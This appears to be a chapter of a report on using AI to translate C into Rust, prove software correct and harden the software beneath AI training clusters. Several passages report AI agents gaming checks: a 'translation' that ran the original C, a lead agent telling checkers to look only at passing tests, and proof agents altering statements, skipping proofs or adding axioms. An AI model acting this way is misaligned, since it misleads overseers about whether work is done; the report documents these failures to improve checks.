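Advocates of rewriting often say that memory errors cause about 70% of vulnerabilities. The figure comes mainly from Microsoft's and Google's studies of their own products. Microsoft reported it as a share of its published vulnerabilities (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026, *ORBIT*), and Google reported it as a share of the serious security bugs in Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome (ThreatDown). *Beyond Source Code* (Tadesse, d'Amorim and colleagues, 2026) cites both companies.

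According to ITPro's *DARPA wants to accelerate translation of C code to Rust*, Consumer Reports applied the figure to browsers and kernels (the cores of operating systems), which is close to its original scope. Other writers have dropped that qualification. A summary on daily.dev wrongly applies the figure to software vulnerabilities in general. Memory errors made up only 18% of vulnerabilities in Securin's count for 2026, because so much software is now written in languages such as Python, Java and PHP, where these errors are rare.

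The 70% figure therefore describes large, heavily attacked programs written mostly in C and C++. It is a reasonable first guess for the operating system under a training cluster, but not for the web tools and scripts that a lab writes itself. It is also a share of flaws, not of break-ins. In Securin's data, attackers weaponized injection flaws, which Rust does not prevent, more often than memory errors.

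### How AI translates a program

*ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual method. It starts with C2Rust, an older tool that converts C to Rust by fixed rules and turns every C pointer into a raw pointer. The resulting Rust behaves like the original C, including its memory errors. Farrukh and colleagues found that about 70% of the lines in C2Rust's output were unsafe, and *C2RustXW* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 90% of the functions were.

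A language model then rewrites the program one function at a time, starting with functions that don't depend on others. Changing a function to accept safe references instead of raw pointers would normally break all the code that calls it. ENCRUST avoids this by splitting the function into a safe inner function, which the model writes, and a thin wrapper that keeps the old name, accepts the old pointers and converts them. The rest of the program can keep calling the wrapper until it is rewritten too, and ENCRUST later removes most of the wrappers.

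After each rewrite, ENCRUST compiles the whole program and runs its tests. If anything fails, the model gets the error message and tries again, up to five times. If it never succeeds, ENCRUST restores the unsafe version of that function so the program keeps working. An AI agent then deals with problems that involve many files, such as global variables, which C allows any function to change.

The last step is to check that the old and new programs behave alike. Most systems run the project's tests or feed both programs the same generated inputs and compare the results. A few use tools that analyze many inputs at once, which is closer to a proof.

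Some systems skip C2Rust and have the model write Rust directly, which leaves much less unsafe code. One of these, ORBIT, translated 24 programs averaging 1,600 lines. On average, about 0.1% of the resulting lines were unsafe, and 22 of the programs passed their tests. Tadesse and colleagues had a model translate from a plain-language description of what the program should do. On 300 small programs, this produced about a sixth as many unsafe blocks as translating the code, but the share of tests passed fell from 98.6% to 95.3%, even after the system had tested and corrected the descriptions. Giving the model both the code and the description brought the pass rate back to 98.3%.

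A model can also appear to succeed without translating everything. Farrukh and colleagues gave a coding agent a 1,212-line program in a single prompt. The agent's version compiled and passed its tests, but it included only 64% of the functions and 3% of the original tests. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, an agent's "translation" ran the original C program. When they tried again, the lead agent told the agents checking the work to look only at tests that already passed.

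### The November 2026 re-test

Each research group reports how many of its translations pass its own check, so the results depend on how good the check is. Hassnain (2026) examined these checks in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, which surveys 34 systems that use language models to translate C into Rust. Only one system's developers report testing its check on translations known to be wrong. For eleven systems, both the original C and the translated Rust had been published in a form that others could run, and Hassnain re-tested all eleven.

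Hassnain ran the C and the Rust on the same generated inputs and compared every output. Some C operations, such as reading past the end of an array, have no defined result, so a translation can't get them wrong. Hassnain therefore counted a difference only on inputs where tests found no such operation in the C program. Differences with the same cause counted as one defect. An AI assistant helped to group them, and a person who checked a sample of nine agreed on the cause of every one.

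All eleven systems had released defective translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, of which 93 were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. Another 54 appeared only on malformed or extreme inputs, which ordinary users are less likely to enter but attackers can supply deliberately. In most of the remaining 13, the Rust code matched a bug fix or a recorded expected answer instead of the C code.

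| System | Translations tested | Defective | Defective but accepted by the system's own check |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| ACTOR | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| RustMap | 94 | 14 | 1 |
| AdaTrans | 100 | 9 | 1 |
| FLOURINE | 286 | 6 | 0 |
| SACTOR | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| C2SaferRust | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| His2Trans | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| RustAssure | 4 | 1 | No record |
| Syzygy | 1 | 1 | No record |
| PtrTrans | 1 | 1 | No record |
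| Total | 986 | 126 | 86 |

About one translation in eight was defective. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the 126, including 56 with an outright error.

One of those 86 is C2SaferRust's version of `tail`, a standard command that prints the end of a file. The command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes, while `tail -n 3` should print the last three lines. The original C program stores the user's choice in a global variable, which the printing code reads later. In the translation, the model stored the choice in a new local variable instead. The printing code still reads the global variable, which is never updated, so a user who asks for three bytes gets three lines. The mistake breaks none of Rust's rules, so the compiler accepted it. C2SaferRust's log lists the rewrite as having passed its tests, but when Hassnain reran them, one failed because of this defect.

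For 81 of the 86, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that would have exposed the defect. VERT's check included a model checker, which examines every possible input up to some limit, but in all 90 recorded passes it never reached the line that compares the two programs. One accepted function returns 9 for an input of 3, when it should return 15. His2Trans replaced a project's tests with 14 of its own, none of which called a function that the model had got wrong. In SACTOR's case, one test program printed that a test had failed but reported success when it finished, and the check read only that final report.

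Some of the accepted defects are mild. Of ACTOR's 26, 14 involve only reading numbers, because Rust's standard function rejects some text that C accepts, such as a number with a space in front. But the total is almost certainly too low, because the re-test misses bugs. When Hassnain planted bugs in translations that had seemed correct, the re-test caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system.

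Several of these systems date from 2024 or 2025, so their defect rates are weak evidence of what the best current models would produce. The weakness in the checks is a bigger concern, since a better model won't fix a comparison that never runs. Where a check compared everything, it worked well. FLOURINE's check had rejected all six defective files that Hassnain found, but the group published them by mistake. Hassnain recommends comparing every output on inputs the repair loop has never seen, confirming that the comparison runs, releasing only what the check accepted, and reporting how the check itself was tested.

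### The best results of 2026

ENCRUST has translated some of the largest programs. Sim and colleagues ran it on 15 C programs totaling 197,706 lines, and all 15 translations passed every test. But the translations still contained about 86,000 unsafe lines, only 37.8% fewer than the roughly 138,000 in C2Rust's output. The tests also ran only 945 of the 2,366 functions, so the model could have changed what the other 60% do without causing a test to fail. For seven of the programs, the tests came from C2SaferRust's benchmark, which had missed most of the defects that Hassnain later found in C2SaferRust's translations.

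Wang and colleagues' system, Reboot, translated six language interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines each, with no unsafe blocks allowed. Interpreters are good candidates for translation because they often run untrusted code. Reboot first strips the C program of nearly all its features. The smallest version of mujs, one of the six interpreters, could do little more than print a string. Reboot then translates this minimal version and restores the features in stages, testing a complete program at each stage.

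Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780. A person had to intervene one to eleven times per translation, for about five minutes each time, mostly to clarify what the agents should do. The six Rust programs passed all the tests Reboot had worked with, but only 62% to 92% of the tests it hadn't been given. Most ran 1.3 to 1.5 times slower than the originals. A lab couldn't deploy an interpreter that fails a tenth of its tests, though it might accept one as a first draft. Newer models would probably do better, since Reboot used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ENCRUST used the even older GPT-4o.

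Companies have gone further with code they control. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to rewrite giflib, a C library for GIF images. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version ran as fast as the original and that the work still needed human oversight. The largest conversion in Botmonster Tech's list is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. AI agents moved its 535,000 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Zig lacks Rust's memory-safety guarantees but is newer than C. Botmonster Tech concludes that one person with AI agents can now convert a big project if it has good tests, but many old C libraries don't have them.

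### TRACTOR and the Great Refactor

DARPA, which ran the AI Cyber Challenge, also funds research on translation. In July 2024 it announced the TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust), arguing that language models might make it possible to rewrite old code on a large enough scale (DARPA, 2024). According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the translated code should match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer's code. Barrett-Wilt (2025) reports in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* that one team from four universities received $5 million.

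MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' systems. On its first set of 150 C programs, six teams passed 82.2% on average, with a range of 48.0% to 98.7%. Farrukh and colleagues tried ORBIT on 13 of the hardest programs, and it passed nine. Some failures came from small differences between similar-looking C and Rust functions. For example, one C function stops writing text at a zero byte, but the Rust function ORBIT chose writes everything.

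A translation can pass such a test and still contain a defect. ACTOR translated programs from a DARPA collection and counted a translation as correct if it passed the collection's hidden tests, yet Hassnain found defects in 26 of the translations that had passed. Researchers are now working on better checks. In August 2026, *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) presented Intel's work on testing at scale whether two programs are equivalent.

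In August 2025, IFP, a US think tank, proposed the Great Refactor. Under this plan, a non-profit organisation would use such tools to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030, for about $100 million. It would start with widely used libraries that have few maintainers and enough tests to check the translation.

The budget is about a dollar a line. Wang and colleagues' six translations cost between 6 and 13 cents a line, and at that rate 100 million lines would cost $6 million to $13 million. IFP expects about 70% of the money to go to expert staff, and in 2025 it already considered human review a bigger bottleneck than translation. The re-test has since strengthened its case for spending on people and better checks.

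IFP also estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at $4.8 million per incident, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. At the resulting average of $27,000 per vulnerability, saving $2 billion would mean removing about 74,000 memory errors from the translated code, or 740 per million lines. That is close to the rate of about 1,000 per million that Google has measured in Android's C and C++. The cost per incident is less certain, since NotPetya alone did far more than $2 billion in damage. The project would also save money only if people installed the translated code.

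According to daily.dev's summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, the project was still looking for its $100 million at the time of the article, and AI tools could reliably translate programs of up to about 5,000 lines with human oversight. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, apparently expects the problem to last a while. *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (Rudra, 2026) reported in August that the company was paying for a three-year research project to translate hundreds of thousands of lines.

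### Writing only new code in Rust

Google has had more success in Android by leaving most of the old code alone. Over 70% of the platform was memory-unsafe code when Google wrote the Android Open Source Project's *Memory safety* documentation, which says that rewriting all of it "isn't feasible". Google's developers write much of their new code in Rust instead.

Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% over six years, and in 2025 they fell below 20% for the first time. Their number also dropped, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share didn't shrink just because other flaws became more common. ThreatDown notes that this happened while the total amount of memory-unsafe code in Android was still growing. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities decay exponentially. Old code gets safer as people find and fix its flaws, and most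 of the remaining flaws are in recent code.

Vander Stoep reports that Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, the one in CrabbyAVIF. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. One case is too few for a precise rate, and people have had less time to search the Rust code. But even if Google had missed four others, the rate would be about a thousandth of the C and C++ rate. Google also undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size, and reviewers spent about 25% less time on Rust changes.

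These are the best results for memory safety from any large codebase covered here, and Google got them without proving that a new program matched an old one. But the results depend on old code being fairly safe, and AI has made that less certain by finding flaws like the 20-year-old one in Firefox. People may have missed other old flaws because finding them took too long, but that is less of an obstacle for an attacker with a good model. A frontier lab that relied on this approach for its operating systems would also have to wait years.

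Google replaces some old code where the risk is highest. Chromium now uses Rust to read PNG images, JSON data and web fonts, all of which can come from a malicious website. A frontier lab could do the same with the small programs in its systems that read data from outside, and write its new code in Rust.

### Who maintains the new version

In a conference talk on TRACTOR, Wallach (2026) expected open-source and defence developers to adopt good automatic translations enthusiastically. Open-source maintainers who adopted one would be taking responsibility for code they didn't write, in a language they may not know well. IFP names the shortage of Rust expertise as a risk, and proposes involving maintainers early and giving them AI tools and documentation.

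Readability matters a lot to the volunteers who would maintain the translated code. Wang and colleagues counted 1,758 lines in the C version of `tail`. Reboot's Rust version has 2,511, while C2SaferRust's has 11,663 and still contains hundreds of raw pointers. Few volunteers would want to maintain C2SaferRust's version.

If the maintainers decline, someone else has to keep a separate Rust version and copy every later change into it, which for a project as busy as curl means several changes a day. A model could translate each change, but somebody would have to check the translations. If a security fix arrived late, the Rust version would be left with a publicly known flaw, and Rust's memory protection wouldn't help if that flaw were a logic error.

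Users also have reasons not to switch. A new version may be slower, or differ in small ways that break programs relying on the old behavior. It may also have new logic errors, while the old version has had decades of fixes. Such errors could explain some of the 44 advisories for Ubuntu's Rust commands. Sergei G notes that a security fix has to pass through every package that depends on the library, and a translated library would spread just as slowly.

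Organisations that control both the code and its distribution can adopt translated code more easily. Ubuntu could change the commands for all its users in one release, and Google can replace a library in its own products. Linux, Windows, Android and Git are keeping their C and adding Rust around it. A frontier lab could install a translated library on its own cluster without persuading anyone else to adopt it. But its engineers would have to maintain the library, and they would need good evidence that it behaves like the original.

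## Proving that code meets its specification

Tests can compare a translated program with the original on only some inputs, and an attacker will look for the ones nobody tested. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover every input. Writing such proofs used to take so much expert time that very few programs had them. AI models can now write many of these proofs, but they are much less reliable at writing specifications of what a program should do.

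### A proof about a small function

Formal verification involves a program, a specification, a proof, and a checker, software that confirms each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

Suppose the program is a C function that looks for a value in a list. It receives the list, a number called *count*, and the value to find. Starting at position 0, it reads one item after another while the position is less than *count*. It returns the value's position if it finds it, and "not found" otherwise.

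The specification has a precondition, which must be true when the function starts, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. Here the precondition is that *count* is no greater than the list's real length. The postcondition is that the function has returned the value's first position, or "not found" if the value isn't among the first *count* items. The specification also requires every read to be inside the list.

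The proof of that last requirement is short. The position *i* starts at 0 and only increases, so it is never negative. The function reads an item only when *i* < *count*, and the precondition guarantees that *count* ≤ *length*. So 0 ≤ *i* < *length* at every read, and the function never reads past the end. The proof doesn't depend on the list's contents or size, so it covers every list that meets the precondition, whereas a single test covers only one list and one value.

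Suppose the programmer typed "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Tests that search for a value the list contains would still pass, because the function stops when it finds the value. It reads too far only when the value is missing and *count* equals the list's length. An attempted proof would expose the mistake because *i* ≤ *count* does not imply *i* < *length*, so the checker would reject that step.

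Any code that calls the function has to come with a proof that the precondition is true. The OpenSSL code behind Heartbleed used a length that the attacker had supplied. A programmer trying to verify that code could not have proved the length correct without adding the missing check.

Researchers write such a specification as {P} C {Q}, meaning that if P is true before code C runs, Q is true afterwards. *FM-Agent* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) explains how this helps with large programs. If {P} F₁ {R} and {R} F₂ {Q} both hold, then so does {P} F₁; F₂ {Q}, where function F₂ runs after function F₁. People can therefore verify each function separately and combine the results.

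For long proofs, experts use a proof assistant such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq (formerly Coq). Its kernel, a small core program, checks every step the same way, whoever wrote it, so a lab can use a proof from a model it doesn't trust. Rust's compiler also checks whole programs, but only against fixed rules, mostly about memory, whereas a specification can cover anything people can define precisely.

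### What proofs cost before AI

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. Its proofs show that the C code does what an abstract specification describes, runs without crashes or undefined behaviour, and enforces rules about which programs may read or change which data.

The project took about 20 person-years and produced over 100,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C, with an abstract specification of about 3,000 lines (He, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*). The proofs have since grown to roughly 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*). *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from the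 UK research agency ARIA, puts the effort higher, at 27 person-years.

CompCert is a verified compiler that translates C into assembly code for a particular processor. A faulty compiler can turn a safe program into a vulnerable one. CompCert's main theorem rules this out for the part of compilation it covers. If the C program has no undefined behaviour, the assembly program does only what the C program allows. ARIA puts the effort at six person-years and the proofs at about 100,000 lines.

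The work of proving a program correct may grow faster than the program itself. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates that it grows with the square of the amount of code. If a program of L lines took P person-years, one of n lines would take P × (n/L)². Starting from seL4's 10,000 lines and 20 person-years, a program of 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years, and the 40 million lines of Linux would take about 320 million. The evidence for this rule comes from very few projects, and a program with well-separated parts might take less work, but verifying Linux by hand would still be impractical.

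### How well AI writes proofs

Most tests of AI provers give the model a program and a statement that people have already written, and ask only for the proof. He et al. and Zhang et al. trained small models on seL4's existing proofs. *RAIN* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) compared a specialised proof agent with general coding agents. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) used Claude Code with only a checking system around it. *ProofCoder* (2026) presents another specialised agent, tested on lemmas, the smaller statements used to build larger proofs.

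| Study | Model | Task | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Small models trained on seL4 proofs | Theorems from seL4 | Up to 77.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | AutoReal-Prover, with 7 billion parameters | 660 theorems from seL4 | 51.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.4 in Codex | 100 theorems from open-source Rocq projects | 96% within ten attempts |
| Kan and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 4,257 lemmas from Iris, a logic for reasoning about concurrent programs | 100%, with up to 30 retries each |
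| *ProofCoder* | GPT-6 Sol | 200 lemmas from a software-verification contest | 60% |

The two seL4 studies used different theorems, so their results don't show which method is better. Both methods did far better than GPT-4, which had proved 27% of an earlier selection of theorems. In He and colleagues' system, the model suggests the next step, Isabelle carries it out, and other tools discard the result if they can find a counterexample. The system then continues from the most promising result. Zhou and colleagues note that the system's success rate fell to around 20% on theorems whose human-written proofs were longer than ten lines.

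General agents with stronger models have done better. When the kernel rejected one of Claude's proofs, the system sent back the error and the remaining goal. Claude proved 79% of the Iris lemmas on the first attempt and took about five minutes per lemma on average, although one took over four and a half hours. It also proved all 217 lemmas that Kan and colleagues tried from RustBelt, a project that verifies parts of Rust's standard library, including unsafe code.

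Human proofs of these lemmas were already public, so Claude may have seen some of them in training, but Kan and colleagues say its proofs differ from the published ones except in trivial cases. Claude also proved 72 lemmas in Lean that had no earlier Lean proofs. For 89 of Zhou and colleagues' 100 theorems, the human proof was short, at most 30 steps. Results also vary between collections. *ProofCoder* reports a lower score, though its agent cost less than ten cents per lemma and might have done better with a bigger budget.

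CompCert has been a harder target. In 2024, an AI system proved 48.3% of 118 CompCert theorems. In *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), coding agents moved the compiler's entire verified core from Rocq to Lean. The agents ran in Codex, first with GPT-5.6 Sol and later with GPT-6 Astra. They proved all 4,908 statements on the project's list in about six weeks, with one expert directing them. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. Most of the others were for managing the work, such as telling an agent to continue or start a new session.

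That is about fifty times faster than the six person-years ARIA gives for CompCert, but the agents could follow existing Rocq proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line proof about one stage of another compiler in about 96 hours. It used as a template a related proof that had taken experts several months. Neither result shows how long a model would need to verify a large program without an existing proof to follow.

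Models can also produce proofs without a human version to copy. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checkable proofs. Proof-writing suits AI because the kernel quickly and definitively accepts or rejects each proof, so a model can try thousands of ideas and keep the ones that work. If this progress continues, writing proofs may stop being the main obstacle to verifying software, but no similar checker exists for whether a specification describes what people want.

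### Verifying whole programs

Proving many separate lemmas is easier than finishing a whole program. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 43 Lean projects adapted from real software, including cryptographic and distributed systems. People checked all 2,705 specifications. The agents had 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove that it met every specification.

The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting, met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8. Ye and colleagues count only complete projects as successes, because code without a proof may contain a bug.

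The hardest specifications were about the program as a whole, such as a requirement that an output account for every relevant input. To prove these, an agent has to find facts that stay true throughout the program and build a library of shared lemmas. In nearly all the completed projects, the agent had used the same lemma for at least two specifications. Agents that got stuck usually kept working on the proof instead of changing the code to make it easier to prove.

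Newer models would probably complete more of the projects, and some of the slower agents were still writing proofs when time ran out. But Vero includes no complex concurrent protocols, and a training cluster depends on many machines working at once. According to the essay on cyber resilience, the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified, partly because researchers lack good ways to reason about such systems.

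### Reasoning without a checker

Instead of a formal proof, a model can also produce an informal argument that the code is correct. This works on larger programs, but the argument is only as reliable as the model.

In Ding and colleagues' FM-Agent, a model writes a precondition and postcondition for each function in ordinary language. It considers how the rest of the program uses the function as well as the function's own code, because a specification copied from faulty code would repeat the fault. The model then goes through the code in small blocks, predicts what will be true after each block, and flags a possible bug if the final prediction doesn't satisfy the postcondition. FM-Agent reports the bug to developers only if it can write a test that triggers it.

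In an AI-written C compiler, for example, one function quickly rejected any word whose first letter was not on a fixed list. The list omitted "n", so the function rejected the valid C keyword "nullptr". A specification based only on the function's code allowed this behavior, but one based on how the compiler used the function exposed the error. Ding and colleagues ran FM-Agent on AI-written systems of 11,000 to 143,000 lines that their developers had already tested. It found 522 new bugs, taking no more than two days per system.

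The tests make the reported bugs credible, but FM-Agent can't show that no bugs remain. In a preliminary experiment, Claude Code correctly predicted the results of small functions in 98.6% of cases. If errors were independent, 100 such predictions would all be correct only about a quarter of the time. A proof kernel checks every step, so a long proof is no less certain than a short one. FM-Agent is therefore better understood as advanced code review.

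### Wrong and incomplete specifications

Ding and colleagues argue that specifications long received little attention because proofs seemed harder. Now that AI can write many proofs, specifications have become one of the main obstacles to verifying large systems.

In *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches for 500 real issues from Python projects, and its patches passed hidden tests for 85% of the issues. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which those patches behaved differently from the developers' own fixes. Excluding patches for which they found such an input lowered the share to 58.2%.

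When the researchers gave Claude a correct formal specification, its success rate on the hidden tests rose to about 95%. Part of the gain came from the specification revealing which functions to change, but Claude's success rate was still about seven percentage points higher than with that information alone. When Claude had to write its own specification, it did no better than without one. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. The most common fault was that a specification correctly described some functions but left out others that the fix also needed.

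Even a specification for one function can easily leave out a requirement. One issue in *SWE-Proof* was about a plotting program that cut off part of a graph. The formal specification requires every point to be inside the plot's boundary, and each side of the boundary to touch a point. Without the second requirement, a program that always drew an enormous boundary would satisfy the specification.

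A statement that is too strong is usually easier to notice, because nobody can prove it. During the CompCert port, agents failed to prove one translated theorem and then found a counterexample, which showed that the translation had dropped two assumptions. Statements that are too weak are more dangerous because the proof succeeds. Before the main proof work began, AI reviewers compared the translated statements with the originals and found that 1,091 had become simply "True". The project had compiled without errors, and the kernel would have accepted a trivial proof of each one.

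A model may also exploit a formal statement that is weaker than intended. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (2026) reports that an agent solved ten of twelve problems from a mathematics competition, but one of its machine-checked proofs used a loophole in how the problem had been formalised. The agent later proved the intended statement.

Researchers can test specifications much as they test code. Ma and colleagues required each of their specifications to reject the original faulty code, and made small changes to the correct code to see whether the specification would catch them. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran the old and new versions of CompCert on more than 18,000 programs and got identical intermediate code each time. However,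 Ma and colleagues already had the correct fix, and Wang, Chen and colleagues had the original compiler, while someone specifying a new system has neither.

Choosing a property that people can state briefly also helps. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes a team that used general-purpose AI to translate zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, then proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This statement is short enough for people to check, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it, and it doesn't cover what happens when an attacker supplies a malformed file. For a frontier lab, "one virtual machine can never read another's memory" would be a useful short specification. A complete specification of who may use the model weights, and for what, would be much harder to write.

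### What the proof takes for granted

A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes to be correct. The theorem about the Lean version of CompCert covers the steps from the parsed C program to assembly code. The trusted base therefore includes the parser and the tools that turn the assembly code into an executable file, along with Lean's kernel and the compiler that turns the Lean code into a working program. An error in any of them could make the final program wrong even though the proof is valid.

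This is still far less to trust than a whole operating system, and researchers can reduce it further. In CompCert, a verified checker inspects each assignment of data to the processor's registers (its small, fast storage slots) and rejects any bad one, so the method that produces the assignments doesn't need a proof. ARIA wants to extend proofs from source code down to the finished program, the processor's instructions and eventually the chip design. It also wants teams to verify the proof checkers.

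Another risk is that proof-writing agents may look for ways around the check. Zhou and colleagues list three that a basic check can miss. An agent can change the statement it has to prove, use a command that skips the proof, or add an axiom, which is an assumption that the proof assistant accepts without proof. To catch these, they compare the statement before and after the agent's work and search for skipped proofs and new axioms. Of the specifications that the best agent failed to complete in Vero, the grader rejected 14% because the agent had cheated. A lab would need the same checks before it relied on an agent's proofs.

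Most specifications describe what a program computes but not how long it takes. A function that checks a password might stop at the first wrong character. Its answers would always be correct, but an attacker who measured the response time could learn how many characters were right and guess the password character by character. Processors can leak data similarly, for instance through the time they take to fetch something from memory.

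Specifications can forbid such leaks, but proving that code meets them requires an accurate model of the hardware. ARIA notes that processor instructions often have only a written description hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that emerge when two manufacturers interpret it differently. ARIA's main claim, that proofs can give defenders the advantage, excludes physical leaks, such as leaks through a chip's power use.

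Attack tests can show whether these gaps matter in practice. According to Ammann, DARPA's HACMS programme built verified flight-control software between 2012 and 2017, including some for a manned helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it. This is good evidence that verified software can withstand skilled attackers, but weaker evidence that it can withstand a state that can work on a target for years and also attack the hardware.

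### Getting people to use verified code

Verified code doesn't protect anyone until people run it. Cloud and chip companies already use some verified components, but many other verified projects have struggled to find users. The essay on cyber resilience gives the example of miTLS, a verified program for encrypting internet connections. Researchers developed it over ten years, but few people adopted it, partly because other programs would have needed rewriting to use it in place of OpenSSL. Firefox did adopt code from HACL*, a verified encryption library, but the code's unfamiliar style was an obstacle.

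Proved code can also be slower. In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), a coding agent wrote compiler optimisations in two versions. It proved one version correct for every program. The other version produced a certificate each time it ran, which a checker used to confirm that particular result. The fully proved version was significantly slower, not counting the time the other version spent producing and checking certificates, because the agent had chosen methods that were easier to prove correct. Some agents in Vero also gave up speed to make their proofs easier.

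AI may also help recover the lost speed. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 hours of working time to improve the Lean version of CompCert. On 29 small test programs, the compiled code took 11.7% less time to run than code from the original CompCert, and the main theorem still held. Given the same time on the Rocq version, the model reduced running time by 2.3%. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the difference may not be due to Lean.

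The result also matters for maintenance, because any change to verified code can break its proof. That would be a serious burden for a project as busy as curl. If agents can repair the proofs as they change the code, maintainers would mainly have to check that the specification still describes the behavior they want and update it for each new feature.

### Projects to verify critical infrastructure

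Several organisations now want to use AI to verify the software that other systems depend on. ARIA has the most concrete plan, a £20 million call to fund three to six teams, typically of two to four people each, to build security components with machine-checked proofs. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, a separate team attacks it for a week, and the original team spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. ARIA hopes that a small team using AI can verify something useful in six weeks, whereas seL4 took at least 20 person-years.

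The call lists the AI inference stack, the software that runs finished models, as one possible target. Ammann, who directs the programme, also includes the systems that train and evaluate models. These are suggestions, and the teams agree on their actual targets with ARIA. The first projects were due to start in September 2026 and end by November 2027 at the latest. In November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page still had an invitation to apply and a promise to announce the successful teams in the coming months.

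Galois, a US company that specialises in formal verification, also lists critical AI infrastructure among its targets. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* sets out a plan to measure how well AI proves properties of software, improve the tools, and then apply them to important systems. Galois, which has a commercial interest in verification, overstates the case when it calls a proof "the last patch you need", because a proof covers only the properties in its specification.

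The essay on cyber resilience recommends starting with widely used programs of under 200,000 lines. Its candidates include the virtual-machine program Firecracker, with about 50,000 lines, and KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, with about 150,000. By its formula, verifying Firecracker would take 500 person-years without AI, 50 if AI made the work ten times faster, and five if AI made it a hundred times faster. For KVM, the figures would be 4,500, 450 and 45. These estimates exclude writing the specifications.

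## The software under a training cluster and who can fix it

Firecracker and KVM are two of the programs that a training job depends on. Below them is the hardware's firmware, and above them are operating systems, tools for starting and scheduling jobs, and the code that trains the model. Several organisations own these layers, so a lab that finds a flaw often can't fix it itself.

### The layers and their owners

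| Layer | What it does | Main languages | Who can change it | Most suitable hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware and management controllers | Start the hardware and control it from below the operating system | C, some Ada and Rust | Chip and server makers | Proofs for start-up code; AI review by the maker |
| Accelerator drivers | Pass work and data between the operating system and the accelerators | C and C++ | Chip makers; Linux maintainers for drivers in Linux | Fuzzing, AI review and patching; Rust for new drivers |
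| Hypervisor | Keeps virtual machines on a shared server apart | C and Rust | Cloud provider; Linux maintainers for KVM | Proofs for the part that enforces isolation |
| Operating-system kernel | Controls memory, files and devices | C | Linux maintainers; a lab can change its own copy | Fuzzing, AI review and patching; Rust for new parts |
| Container tools | Package programs and separate them on one operating system | Go | Open-source maintainers; a lab can change its own copy | AI review and patching |
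| Job schedulers | Decide which machines run which job | Go or C | Open-source maintainers; a lab can change its own copy | AI review, especially of permission checks |
| Machine-learning frameworks | Turn a description of a model into calculations on accelerators | Python and C++ | Companies and volunteers; a lab can change its own copy | Fuzzing of code that reads files; patching |
| Inference servers | Run a finished model and answer requests | Python and C++ | Open-source maintainers or the lab | Fuzzing; Rust for code that reads requests |
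| The lab's own code | Trains and tests models and controls access to them | Mostly Python | The lab | AI review and patching; proofs for the part that guards the weights |

The order matters because a lower layer can usually read or alter everything above it. An attacker who controls the kernel can normally read the memory of every program on the machine, even programs written in Rust or proved correct. A flaw in an ordinary program gives an attacker only that program's permissions, so the attacker needs another flaw in a lower layer to take over the machine. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found several flaws in the Linux kernel and combined them to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. The kernel's maintainers have since patched them.

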